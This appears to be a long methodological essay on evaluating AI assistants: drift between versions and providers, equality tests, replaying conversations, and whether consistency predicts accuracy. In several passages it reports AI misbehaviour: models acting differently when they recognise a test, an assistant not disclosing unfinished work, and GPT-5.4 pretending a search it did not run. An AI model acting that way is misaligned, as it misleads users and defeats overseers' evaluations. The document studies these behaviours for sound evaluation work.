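An evaluator who wants to rely on self-reports has to check them against behaviour first, for the same model and the same kind of act. The check requires many contexts. A correlation of 0.53 over ten contexts has a 95% interval of about −0.15 to 0.87. With 50 contexts, the interval is about 0.30 to 0.70. But an evaluator who has tested 50 contexts has already done much of the testing that the self-reports were supposed to replace, so the check is worthwhile only if many more contexts remain untested.

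Kocielnik and colleagues also suggest using self-reports to choose between models, but their data offer little support for this. They compared the models' average self-reports with their average behaviour in 15 ways, and only two results were statistically significant in the expected direction. With only 11 models, the comparison could easily have missed real relationships.

Self-reports are useful for deciding what to test first. If an assistant predicts that it will disclose unfinished work in 95% of file reviews and 30% of programming tasks, the evaluator has a reason to start with programming. File reviews still need testing, because a model can learn to give the reassuring answer without learning the behaviour.

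## Comparing behaviour across deployments and versions

An assistant that reliably reports unread files in an office product may not do so in a coding tool, even if both products use the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared services that offer open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. In late 2025, providers of the same model often charged similar prices but differed in speed, error handling and how much text the model could take in at once. Li and colleagues run a service that chooses between providers, so they have an interest in such differences.

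### What differs between deployments

| Component | How it could change the assistant's disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| System prompt | One product asks for replies under fifty words |
| Tools | One product can't open spreadsheets, so it leaves different work undone |
| Harness | It ends long runs before the model can write a full closing message |
| Memory | A saved note says that the user dislikes status reports |
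| Filters | A filter replaces part of the reply |
| Numerical precision | The provider stores the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 to cut costs |
| Hosting provider | A lower limit on text length cuts the list of files from the conversation |
| Version | The developer retrained the model last month |
| Users | They bring longer tasks |

Customers can't see some of these differences. *Forty Questions* (2026) cites a scan of 75 open-weight services on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. In 44% of the services, the text sent to the model did not follow its official chat template, the layout that marks who wrote each part. Some providers had also inserted their own system prompts.

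### Replaying tasks or sampling conversations

An evaluator can run the same tasks in every product, several times each. Since the tasks are identical, any difference larger than the variation between repeated runs comes from the products. However, this design misses problems on tasks the evaluator didn't think of, and it doesn't show how often users bring each kind of task. It also can't compare products on tasks only one of them supports.

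The alternative is to draw a random sample of real conversations from each product and check the ones that ended with work undone. This measures what users actually get, but the products also differ in their users and tasks. It requires private data, which exist only after release, and logs detailed enough to show what the assistant left out.

Estimating how often faults occur in ordinary use requires a random sample of conversations. OpenAI has searched for faults in conversations where the user's mood worsened, which were about twice as likely to violate its model specification. This finds faults efficiently, but the fault rate in such a sample is higher than in ordinary use.

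### Adjusting for the mix of tasks

Suppose 80% of the unfinished tasks in product A are short, compared with 20% in product B. Both products disclose unfinished work in 95% of short tasks and 55% of long ones. Their totals are

A: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.87

B: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.63.

The 24-point gap comes entirely from the mix of tasks. To remove it, the evaluator applies the same mix to both products. With half short and half long tasks, both score 75%.

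Two deployments can also have equal totals but behave differently. If B instead discloses in 95% of short tasks and 85% of long ones, its total is 0.19 + 0.68 = 0.87, the same as A's, although its disclosure rate on long tasks is 30 percentage points higher. The size of the adjusted gap then depends on the mix of short and long tasks the evaluator chooses.

| Mix applied to both products | A | B | Gap |
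|---|---|---|---|
| 80% short, as in A | 87% | 93% | 6 points |
| 50% short | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| 20% short, as in B | 63% | 87% | 24 points |

An evaluator should therefore publish the rates for short and long tasks next to any adjusted total, and name the mix.

The relevant mix is the mix of unfinished tasks, because only these count towards the disclosure rate. It can differ from the mix of requests. For example, if a product receives equal numbers of short and long tasks but leaves 10% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones unfinished, long tasks make up 80% of its unfinished tasks.

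A random sample of 100 unfinished tasks from A would contain only about 20 long ones, so their 55% rate would have a standard error of 11 points. Sampling 50 tasks of each kind and then applying the weights reduces it to 7. The categories also need to be narrow, because if "long" means an hour in A and a day in B, the adjustment still compares different work. Replaying a few of B's long tasks in A would show whether this matters.

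### Testing whether two services give the same answers

Two services can have the same disclosure rate and still differ in other ways. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test for any difference in the distribution of answers, meaning the possible answers and their probabilities. The test needs only the text that a service returns. The customer sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets of replies.

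The similarity of two replies to one prompt is the share of positions at which they have the same character. The evaluator averages this similarity within each service's set of replies and between the two sets. The distance between the services, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the sum of the two within-set averages minus twice the between-set average. If the within-set averages are 0.75 and 0.65 and the between-set average is 0.60, the distance is 0.75 + 0.65 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.20. If the services were identical, the three averages would be equal apart from noise, and the distance would be close to 0.

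To test whether chance could explain a distance of 0.20 between the two sets of replies, the evaluator shuffles the replies to each prompt between the sets and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If only eight of the shuffled distances reach 0.20, chance is an unlikely explanation.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of five models. Some versions used lower numerical precision, and others had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's published weights, whether those weights ran at full precision or at 16 bits. All of Together AI's services passed. Liang co-founded that company, as the paper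 discloses, and the team did not share the results with it before publication.

The distance also measures how large a difference is. One provider's version of a small Llama model was as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a large distance doesn't mean worse answers. On programming tasks, distance explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences, partly because two services can fail in different ways.

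A difference can also be trivial. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, a 2025 paper on a related test, traced one provider's deviation to a missing space at the start of each reply. Honest providers don't all serve a model in the same way, so *API-TAIL* (2026) first finds the temperature that best fits a batch of replies, which accounts for many harmless differences in settings. It then counts the replies that remain unusual and compares the count with a threshold set by running the model locally under a range of legitimate settings.

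Passing such a test is weak evidence that two services are the same. The rank-based test detected 4-bit versions of three models more easily than 8-bit versions, and it could barely detect two of the 8-bit versions on mathematics questions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which tested unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, warns that a pass doesn't guarantee that a provider serves the model faithfully, because it covers only the prompts in the test.

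An evaluator can run the same test on labels instead of text. If two closing messages count as similar when both disclose unfinished work or neither does, the distance is 2(p − q)², where p and q are the two disclosure rates. For the long tasks above, it is 2 × (0.85 − 0.55)² = 0.18. This version is unaffected by spacing and style, but it misses changes that the labels don't cover.

### Drift between versions

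A provider can change a service without renaming it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the provider delivers the same model differently, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model. As *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, a published evaluation may then describe a model that customers no longer receive.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) confirms that three bugs in the infrastructure that serves Claude intermittently degraded its responses between August and early September 2025. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

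In the best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, although 12.2% of its answers changed, because corrections offset some of the new errors.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a drift score, defined as the share of requests on which the old and new versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering or declining. It recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh set, and inspecting every request whose outcome changed, since some changes are improvements.

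As in tests of rewording, part of this score is background noise, so the evaluator has to run each version twice and subtract the average rate at which answers change between two runs of the same version. In an opinion survey run by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between the March and June versions. Between two runs of the same version, 2.8% of answers changed for March and 7.0% for June. Subtracting the average of 4.9% leaves a difference of about 22 percentage points between versions.

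For a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, the excess mismatch rate on a task is (p − q)², where p and q are the two versions' rates of the behaviour. If the disclosure rate falls from 0.8 to 0.7, this excess is only 1 percentage point, which raises mismatches from the 37% expected from variation within each version to 38%. Evaluators should therefore also compare the rates themselves, which show the full 10-point fall.

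### When the format changes

Chen and colleagues also gave the models 50 programming problems and submitted each reply directly to an automatic checker. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which made the reply invalid as a program. When the researchers submitted only the code, the March rate was still 52% and the June rate was 70%.

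Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), had raised this objection to the first version of the paper, which didn't check whether the code was correct. They argued that the study showed a change only in how a model responds to a particular prompt, not in what it can do. They also objected to a mathematics test in which every number was prime. After adding 500 numbers that were not prime, they found that GPT-4 appeared to have switched from almost always guessing "prime" to almost always guessing "not prime".

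The revised paper uses equal numbers of primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84.0% in March to 51.1%. A model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50%, so guessing alone doesn't explain the March result. However, the two sets of composites differ in difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so about half were probably even and easy to recognise as not prime.

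A change of format still matters to anyone whose software depends on the old one. Suppose a new version of the assistant moves its list of files it did not read from the closing message to a separate status panel. A checker that reads only the message would report that disclosure had fallen to zero. Users who see the panel are as well informed as before, but a program that forwards only the message would no longer pass on the list. The evaluator should score the output both as delivered and after allowing for the new format.

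### Recent evidence on drift

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) criticises studies of drift for not stating how small a change they could detect. He first compared two samples from the same model to confirm that the measured difference was zero. He then trained two small open models on medical advice, making a growing share of it subtly harmful, and tested whether they sought extra resources, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests. The method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, individual behaviours changed but the overall score didn't.

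One of the two models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. A provider that shortens or disables reasoning to save money could therefore expose a change that earlier tests missed, so evaluators should compare versions at every reasoning setting that users will get. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately in small models, so his results don't show how often ordinary updates cause it.

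Evidence from commercial services is less controlled. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o that gave opposite results a month apart. Its main measure averaged 1.176 over eight repetitions in May and was exactly 0 in all eight in June. The paper calls an unannounced update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the experiment's software could also produce eight exact zeros.

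In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. The paper names a change in the infrastructure as the suspected cause, though ordinary variation between runs could explain a single failure. Its comparisons of Claude versions also found changes that an average correctness score can miss, such as writing JavaScript instead of Python.

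### Forecasting behaviour in real use

A developer can combine the two designs by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. They take a random sample of conversations with the current model, remove the last reply and have the new model write another. An automated judge then counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. They use these counts to forecast how often the new model will misbehave, and repeat the count on real traffic after release to check the forecast.

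OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts for several GPT-5 models were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of about 15 or 7. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. They were more useful when behaviour did change, and were closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

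The largest error was in forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This kept users' prompts the same, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, which suggests that better engineering could reduce them.

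The main study would provide little evidence about the assistant's file reviews because it excluded conversations with attachments and regenerated a single reply rather than a whole task. In a separate test with coding agents, another model simulated the tools' responses. When that model had the original code and records of earlier tool calls, a judge comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

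Outside evaluators rarely have access to such conversations. When Williams and colleagues substituted WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Evaluators can't detect very rare failures with either source, and OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Real conversations can also show which behaviours are worth testing. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations from one week on Claude.ai and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement and not just facts. Claude models identified 3,307 values expressed in the replies. Some appeared mainly in particular tasks, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice.

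"Transparency" appeared in 17.4% of the conversations and varied least between tasks, but the standard deviation of its rate across tasks was still 1.23 times the average. The differences between tasks also reflect what users say, because Claude often repeated a value that the user had expressed. The study therefore describes Claude's behaviour with its actual users but can't show whether Claude would respond the same way to the same request in two products. Claude also judged its own family of models, which may have affected the labels.

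### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. OpenAI says this has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Kaplan cites a case reported by Anthropic in 2026 in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognise by having GPT-5.2 classify complete transcripts by whether they came from an evaluation. It labelled 99–100% of transcripts from standard evaluations as evaluations, along with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

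If an assistant behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, this distorts its score in the same way as a different mix of tasks. Suppose the assistant discloses unfinished work in 95% of the runs it takes to be tests and in 70% of the others. If it correctly identifies 99% of test runs and mistakes 5% of real runs for tests, its disclosure rate is about 95% in the test and 71% in real use.

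A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about this during the task or act on it. In the same study, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested for alignment in 26.8% of its runs on one set of alignment evaluations and in none of its runs on the capability tests, although the transcripts of both were almost always recognisable as tests. An evaluator can measure the effect on behaviour by writing each task both as an exam question and as an ordinary request, then comparing the disclosure rates. Kaplan made a similar check. The questions that looked most like tests revealed no less drift than the others, though he could not rule out an effect.

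## Telling consistent good behaviour from consistent errors

An assistant can behave the same way in every run, prompt wording and product and still be wrong each time. Consistency scores can't show this, because they measure only how much the assistant's runs agree with one another. The evaluator also has to check the behaviour against a rule or an answer key.

### The four combinations

Suppose four assistants leave work unfinished, and the rule requires them to tell the user.

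| Assistant | Disclosure rate | Pairwise agreement | Consistent | Usually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.905 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.65 | 0.545 | No | Yes |
| C | 0.35 | 0.545 | No | No |
| D | 0.05 | 0.905 | Yes | No |

Pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of runs that match, is the same for A and D. Swapping all disclosures and silences wouldn't change this score, or modal share, entropy or outcome consistency. More runs would make each score more precise but wouldn't distinguish A from D. GPT-5.6-luna, which disclosed unread files in only 3 of 78 runs, is very close to D.

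*When Stability Fails* contains a clear case of consistent error. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each picked the top 20 genes from a borderline part of the data ten times, and each model returned its own list unchanged every time. The study compared these lists with the result of a standard statistical program, dividing the number of genes on both lists by the number on either. Gemini scored 1, ChatGPT 0.14 and Claude 0. With 20 genes on each list, a score of 0.14 means they shared only five.

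In another test, Claude named 20 genes per run that weren't in the data. An evaluator can catch this kind of consistent error without an answer key by checking each name against the table the model received. An evaluator can likewise check the assistant's closing message against the log of files it opened.

### Consistent errors on financial questions

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how many of a model's errors are consistent. They gave 800 questions from three professional exams and a collection of calculations about company accounts to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They altered the questions in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants for each kind of change. Their consistency score is based on the entropy of the answers to the original and its variants, and is 1 if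 all the answers are identical.

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.80 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of 0.80 or more. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

Only 60% of the errors were consistent, compared with about 90% of all results, so consistent answers were more likely to be correct. Accepting only consistent answers reduces the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but the accepted answers still include most of the models' errors.

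Zhang and colleagues argue that a stricter threshold wouldn't help much, because raising it from 0.50 to 1 reduces the share of results that are consistent but wrong only from 7.2% to 5.05%. However, a score based on four answers can take only a few values. If the score divides the entropy by its maximum of 2 bits, three matching answers and one different one score 0.59, and the next possible value is 1. Moving the threshold between those two values would then change nothing for any model. The 77.7% is also hard to reconcile with these rates. At a threshold of 0.80, 5.24% of results are consistent but wrong. About 96% of these (5.05/5.24) have a score of 1, which should mean that all their answers were identical.

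The proportion of errors that were consistent varied with the type of question: 48% on the first level of an exam for financial analysts, 58% on the harder second level and 83% on the calculations. An evaluator can't assume that the 60% is typical of other subjects. Each question also appears about 29 times in the results, under different changes and test configurations, so the 1,213 consistent errors come from far fewer separate questions.

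Comparing two models catches only some of these errors. Of 4,264 items that both models answered, both were wrong on 282 and consistently wrong on 159 of those. If their errors were independent, we would expect about 45 shared errors. Some of this overlap arises because hard questions are hard for both models.

Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample of answers before relying on agreement in a new field. The sample shows how many errors remain among the answers the filter accepts.

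### Task difficulty as a confounder

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, looked at agents' actions instead of their final answers. Four models each attempted 200 questions ten times, using tools to search for and retrieve text. The questions required combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. When a model used at most two different sequences of actions across its ten attempts at a question, it was right 82–87% of the time, depending on the model. When it used four or more, it was right 41–65% of the time.

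Task difficulty could produce such a gap by itself. An agent may take the obvious route to an easy question's answer every time but try many routes on a hard one. Suppose an agent has 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and within each group its accuracy doesn't depend on its consistency.

| | Consistent tasks | Inconsistent tasks | Accuracy in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 20 | 90% |
| Hard | 20 | 80 | 40% |

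Over all tasks, the agent is right on 80% of those it handles consistently (72 + 8 out of 100) and 50% of those it handles inconsistently (18 + 32 out of 100). But making this agent more consistent wouldn't make it more accurate.

To control for difficulty, Mehta sorted the questions by how often the four models answered them correctly. On the 132 easy questions, consistent cases were more accurate than inconsistent ones by 7 to 17 percentage points for three models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right over 90% of the time in both. On the 32 medium questions, consistent cases were more accurate for all four models. Difficulty therefore explains much of the original gap, but probably not all of it. The adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because each model's own results count towards the difficulty rating. An evaluator can avoid this by rating difficulty from the other models' results.

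Models behaved consistently in 61 cases on the 36 hard questions, and the scoring program marked 52 of those cases (85.2%) wrong. But a question counted as hard only if the models got it right less than 40% of the time, so most answers in this group were bound to be wrong. The more useful comparison is between consistent and inconsistent cases on hard questions. Three models were 4 to 6 points less accurate when consistent, and GPT-5 was 9 points more accurate.

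Even that small reversal seems to come from the scoring. About 30% of the 52 answers were correct but written slightly differently from the answer key, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". This leaves about 36 of the 61 cases, or 60%, as real consistent errors. When Mehta scored the answers by how many words they shared with the answer key, consistent cases were more accurate for all four models, by 9 to 16 points.

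### Inconsistency as a warning sign

Even if inconsistency and errors are linked only because hard questions cause both, a user who doesn't know which questions are hard can still learn something when an agent gives three different answers to one. The confounding matters to a developer who hopes to improve accuracy by training for consistency, because more consistent answers may not be more accurate.

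Mehta compared taking the majority answer from three runs of the same question with accepting an answer only if all three runs agree.

| Model | One run right | Majority right | Right when all three agree | Questions on which all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
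| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Majority voting barely helped, because when an agent makes the same mistake in most runs, the majority answer is wrong. Requiring agreement between runs raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three models, but it left 38–46% of the questions for someone else to answer and tripled the cost. Requiring agreement hardly helped Gemini, so a developer has to test it on the model they plan to use.

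Disagreement between runs also predicted errors better than the models' stated confidence did. Given one question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, disagreement identified the wrong one 65–74% of the time for the three models compared. Stated confidence did so 48–55% of the time, about as well as guessing.

Disagreement between runs is least useful as a warning of errors in the most consistent systems. Consistent errors made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. The assistants in the opening table are an extreme case. Checking every task on which three runs don't all match would cover 68% of assistant B's tasks but only 14% of A's and 14% of D's, and would miss nearly all of D's silences.

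### Models that agree with their own work

Developers often have a model check its own output, for instance by reviewing a program it has just written. This works only if the model applies the same standard when it writes and when it checks. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether models do this, using ten models and 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule. In each of 12 tests, a model produces something with a specified property, and the same model then judges it in a related prompt. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then solves the new question. Scoring requires no answer key, since it only records whether the two steps agree.

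Chance agreement depends on the number of possible answers, so Mancoridis and Hitzig correct each agreement rate for it. They use the same formula as kappa, but fix the chance level at 1/2 for a yes-or-no judgement and 1/K for a choice among K options. An observed agreement of 0.80 therefore becomes 0.60 on a yes-or-no test and 0.75 on a test with five options. Because the chance level ignores how often the model gives each answer, a model that says yes to everything will look consistent whenever "yes" counts as agreement. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate this tendency from real consistency.

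They then compared these scores with how often the models repeated medical errors that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these errors, even after adjustment for their scores on a medical exam. A rise of 0.2 in consistency was associated with about 25% higher estimated odds of repeating an error. The link is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but it is based on differences between only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict errors on that concept (p = 0.66).

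The result also depends heavily on one of the 12 tests, which measures whether a model will endorse a correct answer that it has supported with incomplete reasoning. Without this test, the link is much weaker. A model that accepts incomplete reasoning could plausibly also leave out a safety warning, which is one of the confirmed medical errors. In that case, the errors would come from low standards, not from consistency itself.

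This doesn't contradict Mehta's results, which compare one model's answers to different questions. An evaluator can use disagreement to decide which of a model's answers to check, but neither study supports choosing the most consistent model on the assumption that it is likely to be the most accurate.

### Consistent answers and the reasons given for them

A model can also be consistently right on a test for reasons that will fail elsewhere. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions from a medical exam and asked for the clinical facts behind each answer. The researchers then removed these facts from the question one at a time and checked whether the answer changed. On average, removing a fact changed the answer for only 23.3% of the facts. Removals changed the answer less often on questions that a model answered more consistently (a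 correlation of −0.466).

Bolla and colleagues conclude that a consistent model may be using a stable shortcut. But their method produces part of the correlation between consistency and low reliance on cited facts. If two runs of an unchanged question match only 60% of the time, removing a fact will seem to change the answer about 40% of the time, even if none of the facts matters. The score doesn't subtract this background rate, so inconsistent models appear to rely more on the facts they cite. An answer supported by several independent reasons will also stay the same when any one of them is removed. The study still shows that evaluators shouldn't treat a repeated answer as evidence for the explanation that comes with it.

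### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of a model's error is steady and how much varies from run to run. They want to know whether future AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. They use a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the system's average result and the target, and variance is how much the results scatter around that average. Suppose the assistant discloses unfinished work in 80% of runs. If disclosure counts as 1, silence as 0 and the target is 1, the average result is 0.8. The squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Their sum is 0.20, the share of runs in which the assistant doesn't disclose unfinished work.

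Error-incoherence is the variance summed over all tasks, divided by the error summed over all tasks. For the assistant's single task, it is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. A value of 0 means the errors are the same on every run, and 1 means all the error comes from variation between runs.

| Task | Target |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU) | The correct answer |
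| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench) | A repair that passes every test |
| Questions about safety, such as accepting changes to the model's goals | The intended answer |
| A mathematical search that small, specially trained models imitate | The lowest point of a function |

The language models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and ran each set three times, so the variance in those answers includes the effect of changing the examples as well as chance between runs. Thirty answers keep the small-sample error low. Over many pass-or-fail tasks, the plain formula would make the ratio about 3% too low with 30 runs and 20% too low with five.

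The clearest result is that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question into those with more and less reasoning than the median. The longer answers had clearly higher error-incoherence, although their accuracy was about the same. Difficulty can't explain that difference, since both groups cover the same questions.

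A larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect in the opposite direction, slightly reducing error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

The effect of model size on error-incoherence was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions. Their error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. In the mathematical search, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so their remaining errors were more incoherent.

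Averaging several answers also reduces variance. With o4-mini on the science questions, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. If the assistant's errors behaved this way, averaging four runs would reduce its variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and its error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. But once the assistant has sent a closing message, it is too late to average it with others, and an agent often can't undo its actions to try again.

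### What the ratio measures

For one pass-or-fail task with success rate p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so it equals p, the success rate.

| Success rate | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
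| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

An assistant that improves from 0.5 to 0.9 makes a fifth as many errors, and its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Its error-incoherence still rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because its squared bias falls faster, from 0.25 to 0.01. Someone who read this ratio as a measure of unreliable behaviour would conclude that the assistant had got worse.

Over several tasks, the ratio is the chance that a second run of the same task succeeds after a failed run. For example, an assistant that discloses in 95% of file reviews, 90% of travel bookings, 85% of spreadsheet tasks and 30% of programming tasks has an average rate of 75%. Its variances add up to 0.475 and its errors to 1, so its error-incoherence is 0.475. An assistant that discloses in 75% of runs in every situation has an error-incoherence of 0.75. The two fail equally often, but rerunning a failed task is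 much more likely to succeed with the second assistant.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the ratio also depends on whether the errors are alike. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly in 40% of runs, and the evaluator scores each answer by its squared distance from the correct one. The ratio is 0.4 if all the errors fall on the same wrong option and 0.6 if they are spread evenly over the three wrong options.

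For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a logarithmic version of the ratio, which can change more abruptly. If a model gives firm answers to a two-option question, raising its success rate from 40% to 60% raises this version from 0.67 to almost 1. They report similar patterns with squared distances.

Ordinary improvement could produce both trends with model size. The table shows two hypothetical groups of ten questions. One easy question has a faulty answer key, so every correct answer to it counts as wrong.

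| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on nine easy questions | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Success rate on the easy question with the faulty key | 0 | 0 |
| Error-incoherence, easy group | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Success rate on ten hard questions | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Error-incoherence, hard group | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The large model is better on both groups, yet the ratio falls on the easy questions and rises on the hard ones. Hägele and colleagues assume their answer keys contain no errors. A question that the model consistently gets wrong for any other reason would affect the ratio in the same way as a faulty key. The results for reasoning length are harder to explain this way, because accuracy was about the same for longer and shorter answers.

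### Criticism and replies

Hägele and colleagues chose a ratio to compare models with very different error rates. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, adds that AI companies already work hard to reduce the total number of errors, but not to change how those errors divide into bias and variance. The ratio is meant to describe the errors that remain.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper and its publicity blur the line between this technical meaning of "incoherent" and the everyday one. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, although it hardly ever fails. RobertM says a rock would count as perfectly coherent, and so would a broken model that always gives the same output.

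Sohl-Dickstein accepts the point about the broken model, but says the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies what the rock should do. He also thinks the model with tiny bias would be better, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ from one run to the next. That is a reasonable argument about the model's failures, but it depends on the tiny bias, not the high ratio. An assistant with a 90% disclosure rate and one with a 99% rate both have high ratios, but the first leaves ten times as many users uninformed.

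They also disagree about whether incoherence rises with model size. RobertM argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more coherent. For example, the ratio fell with size for Google's Gemma 3 models on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answers that two of the three main comparisons show incoherence clearly rising with intelligence. But one of those two is the mathematical search, and the other is a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. The third, the only one in which language models answered questions, gave mixed results.

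The research team, in a reply under RobertM's critique, concedes that the word "coherence" caused confusion and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team adds that the study didn't cover other relevant meanings, such as whether a model's errors within one conversation are related. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence", and the team revised its blog post to say the measure is separate from the overall error rate.

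*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that something unrelated to the models could also explain the paper's results, so they can't settle whether its conclusion is right. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts that errors become less systematic over longer work, but argues that the ratio combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

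Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is strongest for the effect of how long the model works and weakest for the effect of model size. It also comes from 2025 models on tasks with known answers, while the prediction is about very different systems.

### Why bias needs a target

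Variance measures how far a system's runs fall from their own average, so an evaluator can calculate it without deciding what the system should do. Calculating bias requires someone to set a target first, because bias is the difference between that average and the target.

Suppose the assistant discloses unfinished work in 30% of runs where the user asked it to be brief, and the rule doesn't cover such requests.

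| What the rule should require | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always disclose | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
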